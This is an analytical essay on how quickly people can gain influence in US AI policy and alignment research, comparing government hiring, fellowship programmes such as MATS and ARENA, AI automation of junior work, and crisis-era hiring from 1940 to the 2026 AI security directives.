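Dean Ball's four months in the White House show how quickly an outsider can get to write an important document. He told Lawfare, a law and national security publication, that he had been told leading the drafting of the AI Action Plan would be a large part of the job. The interview series Statecraft calls him the plan's "organizing author".

The plan would have appeared without Ball. President Trump ordered it on 23 January 2025, with a deadline of 180 days. Ball joined in mid-April (MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*), when nearly half of that time had passed. The plan's official authors were three much more senior people, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio (CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*). Its overall aim of "winning the AI race" was also the president's.

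Ball's influence must have been on which ideas went into the 23-page plan and how it expressed them. A replacement with different interests could have produced a noticeably different list of recommendations under the same headings. But in *America's AI Action Plan*, Ball thanks his colleagues and the thousands of people and groups who submitted comments, so some of the ideas came from them. If the White House ever releases the drafts from before and after his arrival, comparing them would be the best way to identify his contribution.

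His case shows that a person can do this kind of work without 13 years of promotions. But he had to be invited, and he was already known for his writing on AI. He told Lawfare that carrying out the plan would take an entirely separate set of skills, which was one reason he left. The staff who then had to turn the recommendations into budgets and rules could still strengthen or shelve them.

### When superiors overrule staff

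Staff can't get a policy adopted through good drafting alone if powerful people oppose it. The Office of the National Cyber Director may have led drafting of the June 2026 executive order, but Horizon, citing press reports, says that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pushed for the voluntary approach. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version.

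Congress's attempt to block state AI laws in 2025 failed in a similar way. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws as part of a large budget bill. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so the Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Staff presumably did most of this clever drafting, but senators removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Another drafter might have found wording that a few more senators could accept, but many objected to the aim itself.

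These cases also make it easy to give staff too much credit. When Senator Mitch McConnell's deputy chief of staff, Rohit Kumar, left in 2013, McConnell told the Senate that he couldn't have made three major deals with Vice President Biden without Kumar. That may well have been true, but people are generous in farewell speeches. Former officials seeking jobs or book deals also have reasons to describe themselves as central. And people rarely write long articles about aides whose excellent memos were ignored, so the published cases make influence look more common than it is.

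### How staff can do harm

An aide who can improve a policy can also make it worse. 80,000 Hours warns that people in government could accidentally:

- tie AI safety to one political camp, which makes it easier for the other side to dismiss
- give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is
- suppress technology that would have been very beneficial

Mistakes in government are also harder to fix than mistakes in a think tank report. If the rule's exemption of Nvidia's A800 chip was a mistake, Commerce took a year to correct it, even though Nvidia had been open about the new chip.

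Inexperienced staff can do the most harm in offices where they have the most influence. If a member of Congress defers to a 25-year-old because nobody else in the office understands AI, nobody there can catch her mistakes. She might define an advanced model by how much it cost to train, without realising that the definition will miss equally capable models as training gets cheaper. A lawyer would check whether the definition was enforceable but probably wouldn't notice that problem.

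Urgency can remove another check. Commerce issued the 2022 controls as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has responded to public comments. That stopped companies from rushing to ship chips while the government consulted, but chip engineers outside government couldn't point out weaknesses in the published text before it became law.

A junior drafter can do a lot to reduce these risks. She could list ten AI systems that a definition should cover and ten that it shouldn't, then check each against the text. She could also ask an opponent of the policy how they would get around it. 80,000 Hours gives more general advice, such as building expertise first and avoiding actions that might have a big negative effect. That is sensible, but in an understaffed office the alternative to an inexperienced drafter may be somebody who knows even less about AI.

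### When a junior person makes a big difference

80,000 Hours claims that "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference", because decision-makers often defer to experts. Junior staff can probably improve a threshold or get a loophole closed before a rule comes out, but they rarely decide whether the government regulates AI at all. How much they can do depends heavily on the job.

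| | More influence | Less influence |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the office | One or two people understand AI | A team of specialists checks everything |
| The boss | A committee chair, or a new member who wants to pass laws | A member with little power over AI bills |
| Timing | The office is writing a bill or rule now | Nothing is moving |
| The question | Technical, with no party line | Party leaders have already taken sides |

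The second row has the strongest evidence. It fits the findings of Crosson and colleagues on chairs and new members, and Kao and Ji found that excellent staff can't fully make up for an ineffective member. An aide who wants to affect AI law should therefore choose her boss at least as carefully as her job title.

The first row is based more on argument than on measurement. *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry* (2026) argues that agencies influence Congress's agenda more in some fields than in others, depending on the gap in capacity between the agencies and the committees. The same seems likely to apply to individuals, but nobody appears to have tested whether an AI specialist has more influence in an office with no other AI specialists.

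Seniority matters a lot for choosing the government's goals or stopping a bad policy, but much less for improving a policy's text, which a legislative assistant can do within a year or two of arriving in Congress. A person with two job offers could ask each office who drafted its last AI memo or amendment, and how much of the draft was in the final version. If a junior colleague wrote it and the boss kept most of it, that office is probably the better choice.

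## Is it faster to enter technical alignment research?

Getting a first position in alignment research takes about as long as getting a federal job, and the odds are probably worse. After that, research careers seem to advance faster. A good researcher might lead their own work within three to six years, while a civil servant needs five to ten to reach GS-15. Citizenship and clearances also matter much less in research.

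### The usual steps

A common route is self-study, then a short course, then a mentored research programme, and then a job at an AI company, a research institute or a university, though many people skip a step.

The best-known short course is ARENA, which lasts five weeks and runs in London. In May and June 2026 it taught the basics of neural networks, how to study what happens inside a model, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and how to test language models, followed by a week of projects. ARENA reports that participants estimated they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the same material alone. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation, so a disciplined person with ten free weeks could probably skip the course, though they would miss out on the contacts.

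Mentored programmes come next. MATS, the largest of those described here, pairs fellows with experienced researchers in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for 6 to 12 more months of funding, and about 80% of those who apply get it, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, fellows pick a project idea pitched by the company's researchers and spend four months on it. Two smaller programmes are LASR Labs, where teams of three or four write a paper together over 13 weeks, and Pivotal, which takes about 25 fellows for nine weeks.

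| Programme | Length | Places | Support | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks | 30 offers from 571 applications | Accommodation in London | 6 of 26 had a safety job lined up |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, often with an extension | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants, summer 2026 | $19,200, housing and food, winter 2027 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | $3,850 a week, mid-2026 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |

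ARENA and MATS each accept about 5% of applicants, though ARENA's report also gives the number of people selected as 35, which would make its rate 6%. People often apply to several programmes and try more than once, so their chance of eventually getting into one is higher than 5%.

Anthropic's pay is equivalent to about $200,000 over a full year. MATS pays at most half as much per week, plus free housing and food.

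The last column makes the programmes look more effective than they are. All six ARENA participants with jobs had them before the course began, so those jobs didn't result from it. Two others were in hiring processes that came directly from attending. The 75% figure for MATS also covers people in very different positions. In one group that did the extension in 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, according to MATS. But a third of the group were doing independent research, only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% still had no job that December. Anthropic's 35% is the easiest figure to interpret because it counts people hired by one employer that knew them well, though some of them might have been hired without the programme.

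### Why entry can be quick

A hiring manager can read an applicant's paper or run their code, whereas an agency has a harder time judging a memo written for another office, especially if it was confidential. In a review of how it selects fellows, MATS (2026) found that an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal across several cohorts.

Results can substitute for a degree. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, previous machine learning experience or published papers. MATS reports that in an older survey of its alumni, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate. ARENA's latest group had more academic training, as 12 of the 26 participants held a doctorate or were working on one.

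Most technical alignment employers are private, so they can skip ranked lists and veterans' preference, and most of the work needs no clearance. MATS accepts people who aren't US citizens and covers the cost of a visa. The Indian-born graduate who might wait until 2046 to apply for an agency job could start alignment research within months.

Contacts still help, as they do in Washington. MATS found that references from people at AI safety organisations carried more weight in selection than any other kind. In a 2025 survey, alumni could name several ways the programme had helped them. MATS reports that "increased research/technical skill" was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, professional connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and successful alumni are more likely to do so.

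### What slows people down

Mentors are scarce. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and one mentor for every 22 applicants. More money doesn't fix this quickly, because mentors have to be experienced researchers with time to spare, and fellows expect at least an hour a week with them.

Selection is also unreliable. In an analysis of three recent cohorts, MATS found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a timed coding test predicted admission well but didn't predict the ratings at all. The test could still be useful, because MATS never saw how the people it rejected would have done. But a rejection is fairly weak evidence of whether someone would be a good researcher. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and encourages people to reapply.

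(MATS bans applicants from using language models to write their applications, unless a form or test allows it. In summer 2026 it used a language model to grade them.)

A fair comparison has to count the years before the first application. ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme" and selects for programming skill. Its participants included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. A physicist who finishes a doctorate at 28 and then takes a five-week course has prepared for about six years. By then, a college classmate who joined an agency at GS-5 and won every promotion on time could be a GS-14. The physicist's years aren't wasted, since doctoral work teaches people to do research.

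People can also spend a long time moving from one programme to another before they get a permanent job. Suppose a software engineer takes ARENA and then MATS in 2027, and both run on the same dates as in 2026. She applies to ARENA by 8 March, starts on 25 May and applies to MATS by 7 June, while still on the course. MATS runs from 28 September to 4 December. A 12-month extension starting two weeks later would end in December 2028, 21 months after her first application. By then, the Commerce analyst who started in June 2027 would have had 18 months of salary. The engineer would have spent most of the time doing research, but on a series of short contracts, and only if both programmes, which reject about 95% of applicants, accepted her the first time.

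### The two careers side by side

| | Agency analyst | Congressional aide | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to first day | Under 101 days on average (data) | Weeks once an office is interested, often after months of searching (guess) | 57 to 135 days from the deadline, for a fellowship (data) |
| First day to first useful output | Weeks for a memo, six months or more for classified work (guess) | Weeks (guess) | 4 to 12 months for a paper (partly data) |
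| First day to control over decisions or a research agenda | 5 to 10 years to GS-15 (minimum from the rules, the rest a guess) | About 4.5 years to run a member's policy team, without formal authority (estimate from survey data) | 3 to 6 years (guess) |

The two paths are nearly tied in the first row. The range for research comes from the published dates of three programmes, of which Pivotal is the fastest and the winter round of MATS the slowest. But an agency usually offers a permanent job, while a research fellowship lasts a few months. The Horizon Fellowship, at ten months, is slower than any of the research programmes.

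Government work is probably faster on the second row. An analyst's first memo might reach her boss within a month, while research papers take longer to publish than the training programmes last. In the 2025 MATS survey, 73% of the 30 respondents from the seventh round had published something since the programme, against 36% of the 33 from the eighth, who had had less time. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship.

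One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks, and Anthropic says the work became a key part of the protections on its released models. That is about as much influence as someone junior could hope for in either career, and most papers have far less.

The guess of three to six years in the table's last cell is the least well supported. MATS doesn't report how long its alumni take to lead a team, and people may disagree about when someone is "leading" research. During the programme, fellows' control over their projects varies a lot between mentors. In the Anthropic group, the mentor who pitched a project usually makes the main decisions about it, while one biosecurity mentor gives fellows "wide latitude" to choose their own. The guess assumes a year of fellowships and a few years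 working on other people's projects. People who arrive with a doctorate may need less time.

Research and government work also give people control over different things. An independent researcher can choose her own question immediately, but she may not be able to afford the computing power to answer it, and no company has to act on what she finds. A GS-15 official can stop a bad draft from leaving the office. Research is the faster route for someone who mainly wants to choose interesting problems, but anyone who wants to settle what companies must do will eventually need someone in government to agree with them.

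### Is AI replacing junior researchers?

AI now does a lot of the work that junior researchers used to learn on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents were much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

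OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The agents have improved by more than the figures suggest if researchers now give them harder work, and by less if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models decide what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, a more senior research skill than carrying out tasks. Each model proposed experiments for eight research problems, and the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code every time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

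Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Each run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. They are therefore probably overtaking people more slowly than the efficiency trend suggests.

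The tasks also suited the models because each had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Alignment researchers often have no such score. For example, nobody has a simple test of whether a model would behave well in an unfamiliar situation.

The strongest human experts also began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. A junior researcher can learn to do this. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

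TasteVal gives little support for the view that people will remain the source of original ideas. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

Choosing the problem is a better candidate, and TasteVal doesn't test it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with what human researchers later published. The models reached 18% of the human level at matching the ideas. Blinded experts rated the proposals below the real papers, especially on their chance of success, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This suggests that the models didn't score low because they had better ideas than the humans.

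Junior researchers who only carry out experiments designed by others are therefore most at risk from AI agents. Many fellows start by working on a mentor's idea, so if agents take over that work, newcomers will have fewer chances to build the judgement that senior researchers need.

The programmes have grown anyway so far. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 people have now taken part in the programme. The summer 2026 MATS cohort was the largest yet. At OpenAI, work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and partly because some staff moved from other teams after a security incident in July. None of these figures measures how many of the new places were paid jobs for beginners.

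OpenAI's researchers gave a more worrying answer in a hypothetical survey. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The researchers didn't have to say which colleagues they would give up, but the obvious choice is people whose work the agents already do.

Agents aren't cheap, which gives newcomers some protection. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at customer prices. That is about three times an Anthropic fellow's pay per working day, based on the weekly stipend in Anthropic's job description. But the agents may do more than three times as much work as a fellow, OpenAI's real costs are probably lower, and prices keep falling.

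eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, for now, people decide what needs doing while several agents work on limited pieces of it. A newcomer can prepare by running a small project from start to finish, with agents writing most of the code. She would practice choosing the question and checking the answer, and have something to show a mentor.

### Is AI replacing junior policy staff?

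Some entry-level policy jobs look just as exposed to automation. A language model can draft a legislative correspondent's replies to constituents in seconds. Agents can also sort thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, or check a draft definition of "advanced model" against a list of real systems. That work used to take an analyst a week and might now take an afternoon.

That doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. A House office that no longer needs a correspondent could use the money to hire a second legislative assistant, and an agency with two AI specialists has more work than they can do. Policy memos also have no quick, reliable scores like those in TasteVal. An accurate memo may still fail because the committee chair promised a colleague something else last week, and the aide who knows about the promise probably learned of it in a hallway conversation.

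Secrecy protects jobs less than it might seem. Commercial models already run on classified military networks, so a clearance won't always keep an analyst's work away from AI. Responsibility may protect jobs more. If a model gets a threshold wrong in an export rule, a named official still has to explain the mistake to Congress, and will want someone they trust to have checked the rule.

Junior policy work is probably a little safer than junior research for the next few years, because it depends more on trust and less on tasks with a clear answer. This is a guess based on the nature of the work, and it applies better to a legislative assistant than to someone who mostly writes summaries.

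### Technical jobs inside government

People don't have to make a strict choice between alignment research and policy work, because several government offices need staff who can test a model and explain the result to officials. Horizon's survey describes the main offices.

The Commerce Department's testing centre has voluntary agreements with the leading AI companies, and has also evaluated foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. The NSA's AI Security Center works with the testing centre on evaluations. Under the June 2026 national security memorandum, the Security Center must also form partnerships with willing companies, which could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting their staff and research that no company could do alone. The Energy Department has to commission an AI "test range" for national security. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have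 classified facilities and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so they are a likely place to test whether a model could help somebody build one. Outside organisations run these laboratories, so their researchers aren't civil servants.

The skills overlap heavily with alignment research. ARENA spends a week on evaluations, and its participants' average confidence in the subject rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. The two careers are closely connected in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute supplied mentors for MATS in summer 2026 and one of its researchers spoke at ARENA.

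For an American with technical training, these posts avoid part of the usual trade-off. A tester could influence decisions about a particular model long before she reaches GS-15, because the officials above her can't easily check her results. She still has to go through federal hiring, meet the citizenship requirement and, at the NSA, get a full clearance.

A less obvious drawback of starting in government is that a researcher may not be able to publish. The Commerce Department's centre has stopped publishing its research, and classified results stay secret. After three years, she might be excellent at testing models but have nothing she could show a laboratory. Moving from outside research into government is easier, because that research can count towards a higher starting grade. Someone who wants to do both should probably do the research first, unless a government office offers work she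 could publish.

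## Can a crisis put people into senior work faster?

A crisis can put people into senior government work within weeks, but most of those people were already senior elsewhere. During the Second World War, heads of companies and universities very quickly took charge of new federal agencies, and a few physicists in their twenties ran research groups. The AI security scare of 2026 has led to two presidential directives and several hiring schemes, but there is little public evidence so far that it has given newcomers much power.

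### A dollar a year

In May 1940, as German troops advanced through France, President Roosevelt asked William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to organise industrial production for rearmament. Knudsen, who was 61 and had spent his career in manufacturing, was at work in Washington within days. Hundreds of other executives followed over the next two years, many for a salary of one dollar a year.

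The one-dollar salary got around an 1884 law that barred the government from accepting voluntary services, partly because volunteers sometimes sent a bill afterwards. The executive could live on what his company still paid him, but this meant that a man on a steel company's payroll might help decide how much steel the government bought. Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending attacked the practice in January 1942. Donald Nelson, who had just taken over the new War Production Board, kept the practice, replying that he couldn't get the experts he needed any other way.

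The government loosened the rules for ordinary staff too. From March 1942 the Civil Service Commission used simplified tests and made "war service" appointments, which would end no later than six months after the war. Federal civilian employment grew from about one million in 1940 to 3.8 million in 1945.

Scientists came in by a different route. On 12 June 1940, Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran a private research foundation, took Roosevelt a short written plan for a committee on weapons research. Roosevelt approved it immediately, and the committee existed 15 days later. In 1941 it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush led. OSRD put few of its scientists on the federal payroll. Instead, it signed more than 2,200 contracts, mostly with universities and companies, which employed the researchers. A physicist could therefore join a major weapons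 project without taking a civil service test or waiting for a federal vacancy.

| Person | Earlier position | Emergency post | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Knudsen | President of General Motors | Head of industrial production for rearmament, 1940 | 61 |
| Vannevar Bush | President of a research foundation | Chair of the weapons research committee, 1940 | 50 |
| Lee DuBridge | Physics professor | Director of the radar laboratory at MIT, 1940 | 39 |
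| John Kenneth Galbraith | Economist at Princeton | Head of federal price control, 1941 | 32 |
| Robert Wilson | Physicist at Princeton | Leader of the cyclotron group at Los Alamos, 1943 | 29 |

The younger people in the table mostly worked in laboratories. DuBridge's radar laboratory grew from a few dozen people in late 1940 to nearly 4,000 in 1945, so it constantly needed new group leaders and promoted many from within. At Los Alamos, which the University of California ran for the Army, Richard Feynman was in his mid-twenties when he led a group of theorists. The people who allocated funding in Washington were usually much older and had already run something large.

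Galbraith is the best example for anyone who hopes to get real authority young. At 32 he took charge of national price control. But he had already taught at Harvard and held several government jobs, and the official who hired him knew his work. He made enemies in business and Congress, and was out of the job two years later.

These cases are famous, so they are a biased sample. Thousands of other people joined wartime agencies in 1942 and spent three years on clerical work such as filing ration forms. A fairer test would be to check what everyone who joined one agency in the same month was doing a year later.

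### Fifty thousand screeners

There are better figures for the hiring after the September 2001 attacks. On 19 November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to put federal screeners into every US commercial airport. The law let the agency set its own terms for hiring, pay and dismissal, outside most of the usual civil service rules. The TSA hired more than 50,000 screeners and met the deadline.

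Hiring the screeners so quickly was expensive. A contract for recruiting and testing them grew from about $104 million to more than $700 million. Many screeners also started work before their background checks were finished, and in 2003 the agency dismissed about 1,200 people after those checks found criminal records or false statements.

TSA hired tens of thousands of newcomers to check bags, but almost none of the new jobs involved making policy. People with long government careers decided how the checks would work. The agency's first head, John Magaw, was 66 and had run the Secret Service, and the second was a retired admiral who had commanded the Coast Guard.

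In 2020, Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the government's Covid vaccine programme under a contract that paid him $1. As a contractor, he avoided the ethics rules that could have made him sell his shares in drug companies. He was 60 and had worked in the industry for about three decades.

### Why a crisis speeds things up

In normal times, people usually have to wait for a vacancy to be promoted to the higher grades. Every post in a new agency is vacant, so when Bush's committee opened, he could fill its top posts with people he had known for years.

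New money matters just as much, because a manager can't fill posts without a budget. Waived procedures then cut the weeks between choosing someone and having them start work. Finally, leaders who face a problem they don't understand become willing to listen to people they would normally ignore. Roosevelt had much more reason to see a research administrator in June 1940 than in June 1939.

The same hurry makes leaders choose people they already know of. A president with two weeks to find a head of war production can't search the country for promising 25-year-olds. He asks people he trusts for names, and they suggest somebody who has already run a factory. Laboratories could take more risks on young people, partly because a senior physicist could see within a month whether a junior one was good.

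Training new people takes longer than most emergencies allow. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States began a talent drive that a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*, calls "unlike anything seen in peacetime". Congress paid for student loans and graduate fellowships in 1958, but a student who began a five-year doctorate with that money in 1959 would have finished in 1964. NASA opened a year after Sputnik with about 8,000 staff, nearly all from the older aeronautics agency it replaced.

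### From Mythos to the June directives

The 2026 emergency began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change". He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned technology company chief executives about their models' security.

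President Trump signed an executive order about two months later, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to set up its clearinghouse for software flaws. It gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework for testing models. Under that framework, the government can have access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

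Treasury couldn't have hired anyone through the normal process in 30 days, so it had to start with people it already employed or could borrow. That is how a department with almost no record in AI policy became central to it so quickly. The likely offices listed in Horizon's survey all existed before Mythos. The one that coordinates Treasury's own use of AI dates from 2025.

The companion memorandum, NSPM-11, came out the same month and gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts" towards the reserve of outside experts. The deadline is weak, since a single planning meeting would arguably satisfy it.

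In some ways 2026 looks like 1940, but the differences are large.

| | Second World War | AI security response, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Large new budgets for agencies and research contracts | Mostly existing budgets |
| Procedures | Simplified tests, token salaries, research by contract | Existing special authorities, with the usual vetting |
| New offices | Whole agencies, with thousands of vacancies | A clearinghouse and a planned reserve, run by existing departments |
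| Demand for expertise | In almost every field | Mainly in cyber security |

Money is probably the biggest difference. Both directives make their instructions subject to "the availability of appropriations", so agencies can spend only what Congress has already given them. The executive order told the budget office to look for existing grant money that could pay for work on finding software flaws. Agencies can reassign people to AI security on those terms but can't create hundreds of new posts.

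### How many people each scheme has placed

By early December 2026, published figures showed a large number of people at work through only one of the main hiring channels, and that channel had started before Mythos.

| Channel | Who it looks for | Latest public count |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Force | Mostly early-career technologists | About 500 at work in November, in all fields |
| Reserve of outside experts | Citizens who hold clearances and have other jobs | Apparently nobody; the recruitment site was still a draft on 1 December |
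| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | Citizens with relevant experience | No public count seems to exist |
| Rebuilding of CISA | Operational and regional staff | About 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September |

The executive order directed OPM to expand Tech Force's route for cybersecurity specialists, so some of the 500 may have been hired because of the crisis, but nobody seems to have published how many. By comparison, the U.S. Digital Corps, an earlier programme for young technologists, had only 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to LawAI.

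The reserve has moved slowly for an emergency measure. On 1 December OPM briefly published a draft recruitment page for it, then removed it, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), which relays a report by the Washington Sun. A spokesperson said that staff had published the draft by mistake. More than five months after the memorandum, the reserve still had no public application form, whereas Roosevelt's weapons committee went from an idea to an official body in 15 days.

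Under the draft, volunteers from technology companies would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, for instance on where advanced models are and aren't reliable. They would probably become "special government employees", a status Congress created in 1962 for people who serve 130 days a year or less. Elon Musk held it while he led the administration's cost-cutting drive in 2025.

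Truman's objection applies to the reserve almost word for word. Officials told the Washington Sun that volunteers would never advise on anything tied to their own employers. The rule is sensible, but the people who know a frontier model best usually work for the company that built it. If an Anthropic model caused an emergency, Anthropic's engineers would have to stay out of it. OpenAI's engineers might have to as well, because their employer could make a lot of money from bad news about a rival. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said of such unpaid roles that "it has been tried, and it has been difficult".

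**The AI Rapid Response Fellowship** is the most practical new route for someone who wants to do policy work. Horizon opened it in June, closed applications on 22 July and promised to start placing people in executive branch offices as soon as possible. The posts are full-time and last one year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship pays more than its ordinary programme, reflecting the urgency. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, lists pay of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Fellows in the ordinary programme get $130,000. The selection process is also lighter than most federal hiring, consisting of interviews, a short work test and reference checks.

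Horizon can move quickly because it picks and pays the fellows itself. But it can't waive a host agency's vetting or control how long an office takes to agree on a start date. A count of fellows at work on 1 December, with their start dates, would show whether the programme is as fast as its name implies.

### Who gets chosen

The entry rules for the 2026 schemes mostly favour already established people. The reserve is for "top non-governmental experts" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026), and the draft website also asked for a clearance. Most people get a clearance only by working for the government or one of its contractors, so a brilliant engineer who had always worked at a start-up couldn't apply.

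The fellowship is more open. Fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience, and senior fellows have 10 to 15 or more. Horizon accepts self-taught expertise, but it wants fellows who can contribute from their first day. It encourages former government staff to apply and prefers applicants who hold or have held a clearance. In an advert for its ordinary fellowship, reposted by Binghamton University, Horizon directs only people with government or policy experience to the rapid version.

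Suppose two engineers, both 27 and equally good at testing models, accept one-year places in the same classified office on 1 September 2026. Nadia already has a Top Secret clearance from a job at a defence contractor. Joe has spent five years at a software company and has never needed a clearance. Nadia can begin classified work almost at once. If Joe's case takes the contractor average of 243 days, he will get his clearance on 2 May 2027, with four months of his year left. An office that needed help in the autumn would choose Nadia.

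In an unclassified office the two would have been on much more equal terms. A crisis probably helps less established people most in unclassified offices with very few AI staff. Joe wouldn't have signed any rules, but he might have written the memo on model testing that everybody in the office used.

The most senior jobs have gone to people who already had power. Jay Clayton, who had earlier run the Securities and Exchange Commission, was already director of national intelligence when he took over the new AI task force in October. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The NSA took a key role in the model-testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). This put the work inside an agency that already had thousands of cleared technical staff.

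Outsiders can still enter at a senior level if they are prominent enough. In June 2025, before Mythos, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, a rank that career officers usually reach after about 16 years. One of them, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, was a leading contender to run CISA a year later, according to Recorded Future News.

A crisis can also help junior people indirectly. A senior CISA official's departure for the White House cyber office in June led to a series of reassignments inside the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). Each such move opens a job for someone more junior, if the agency has the money to fill it.

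A crisis can let people skip many years in government, but rarely the years it takes to build expertise and a reputation. Knudsen skipped a civil service career because he had already had a full career at car companies. Someone who hopes to be useful in the next emergency should probably become known for one relevant skill beforehand, and take a clearance if a job offers one.

The latest emergency will test whether a crisis can put people into senior work faster. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have announced new federal hiring in response, though it would be surprising if they had so soon. The New York Times had reported that the NSA wanted the companies to keep further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. If the government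 recruits for this work, cryptographers who already hold clearances will have a large advantage.

### When the emergency ends

Emergency jobs tend to end when the emergency does. The War Production Board closed in November 1945 and the Office of Scientific Research and Development at the end of 1947, by which time federal civilian employment had fallen to about 2.1 million. People on war service appointments who wanted to stay often had to compete for permanent posts with returning veterans, who had preference by law.

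DuBridge became president of Caltech in 1946, and many young physicists from the wartime laboratories got university chairs. They kept their contacts and reputations, but they no longer had any say over what the government did. Similarly, a rapid response fellow who started in October 2026 would finish in October 2027, perhaps just as the rules she worked on came up for revision.

An emergency can also concentrate power in very few people. The White House had planned to sign an earlier version of the June order in late May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office signing. It cancelled the event after an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). An official who had spent weeks on that draft had no comparable way to reach the president overnight. The order signed in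 June was nearly identical to the May version, so the episode shows that a few outsiders could stop the process, but not that they could rewrite the policy.

### A shrinking agency with more to do

CISA shows most clearly that a crisis doesn't always bring in more people. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, had resigned or lost their jobs since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). One of them was David Stern, the person most responsible for a programme that warns organisations about ransomware attacks. The agency has also had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration ended.

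CISA's workload has grown in the meantime. The June order directed it to issue binding instructions to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks, and one of these gives agencies three days to deal with their most dangerous software flaws. CISA must also help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, and it shares the lead on the classified benchmark. In August, federal agencies warned of an "active threat" to critical infrastructure from attackers who used AI-generated tools.

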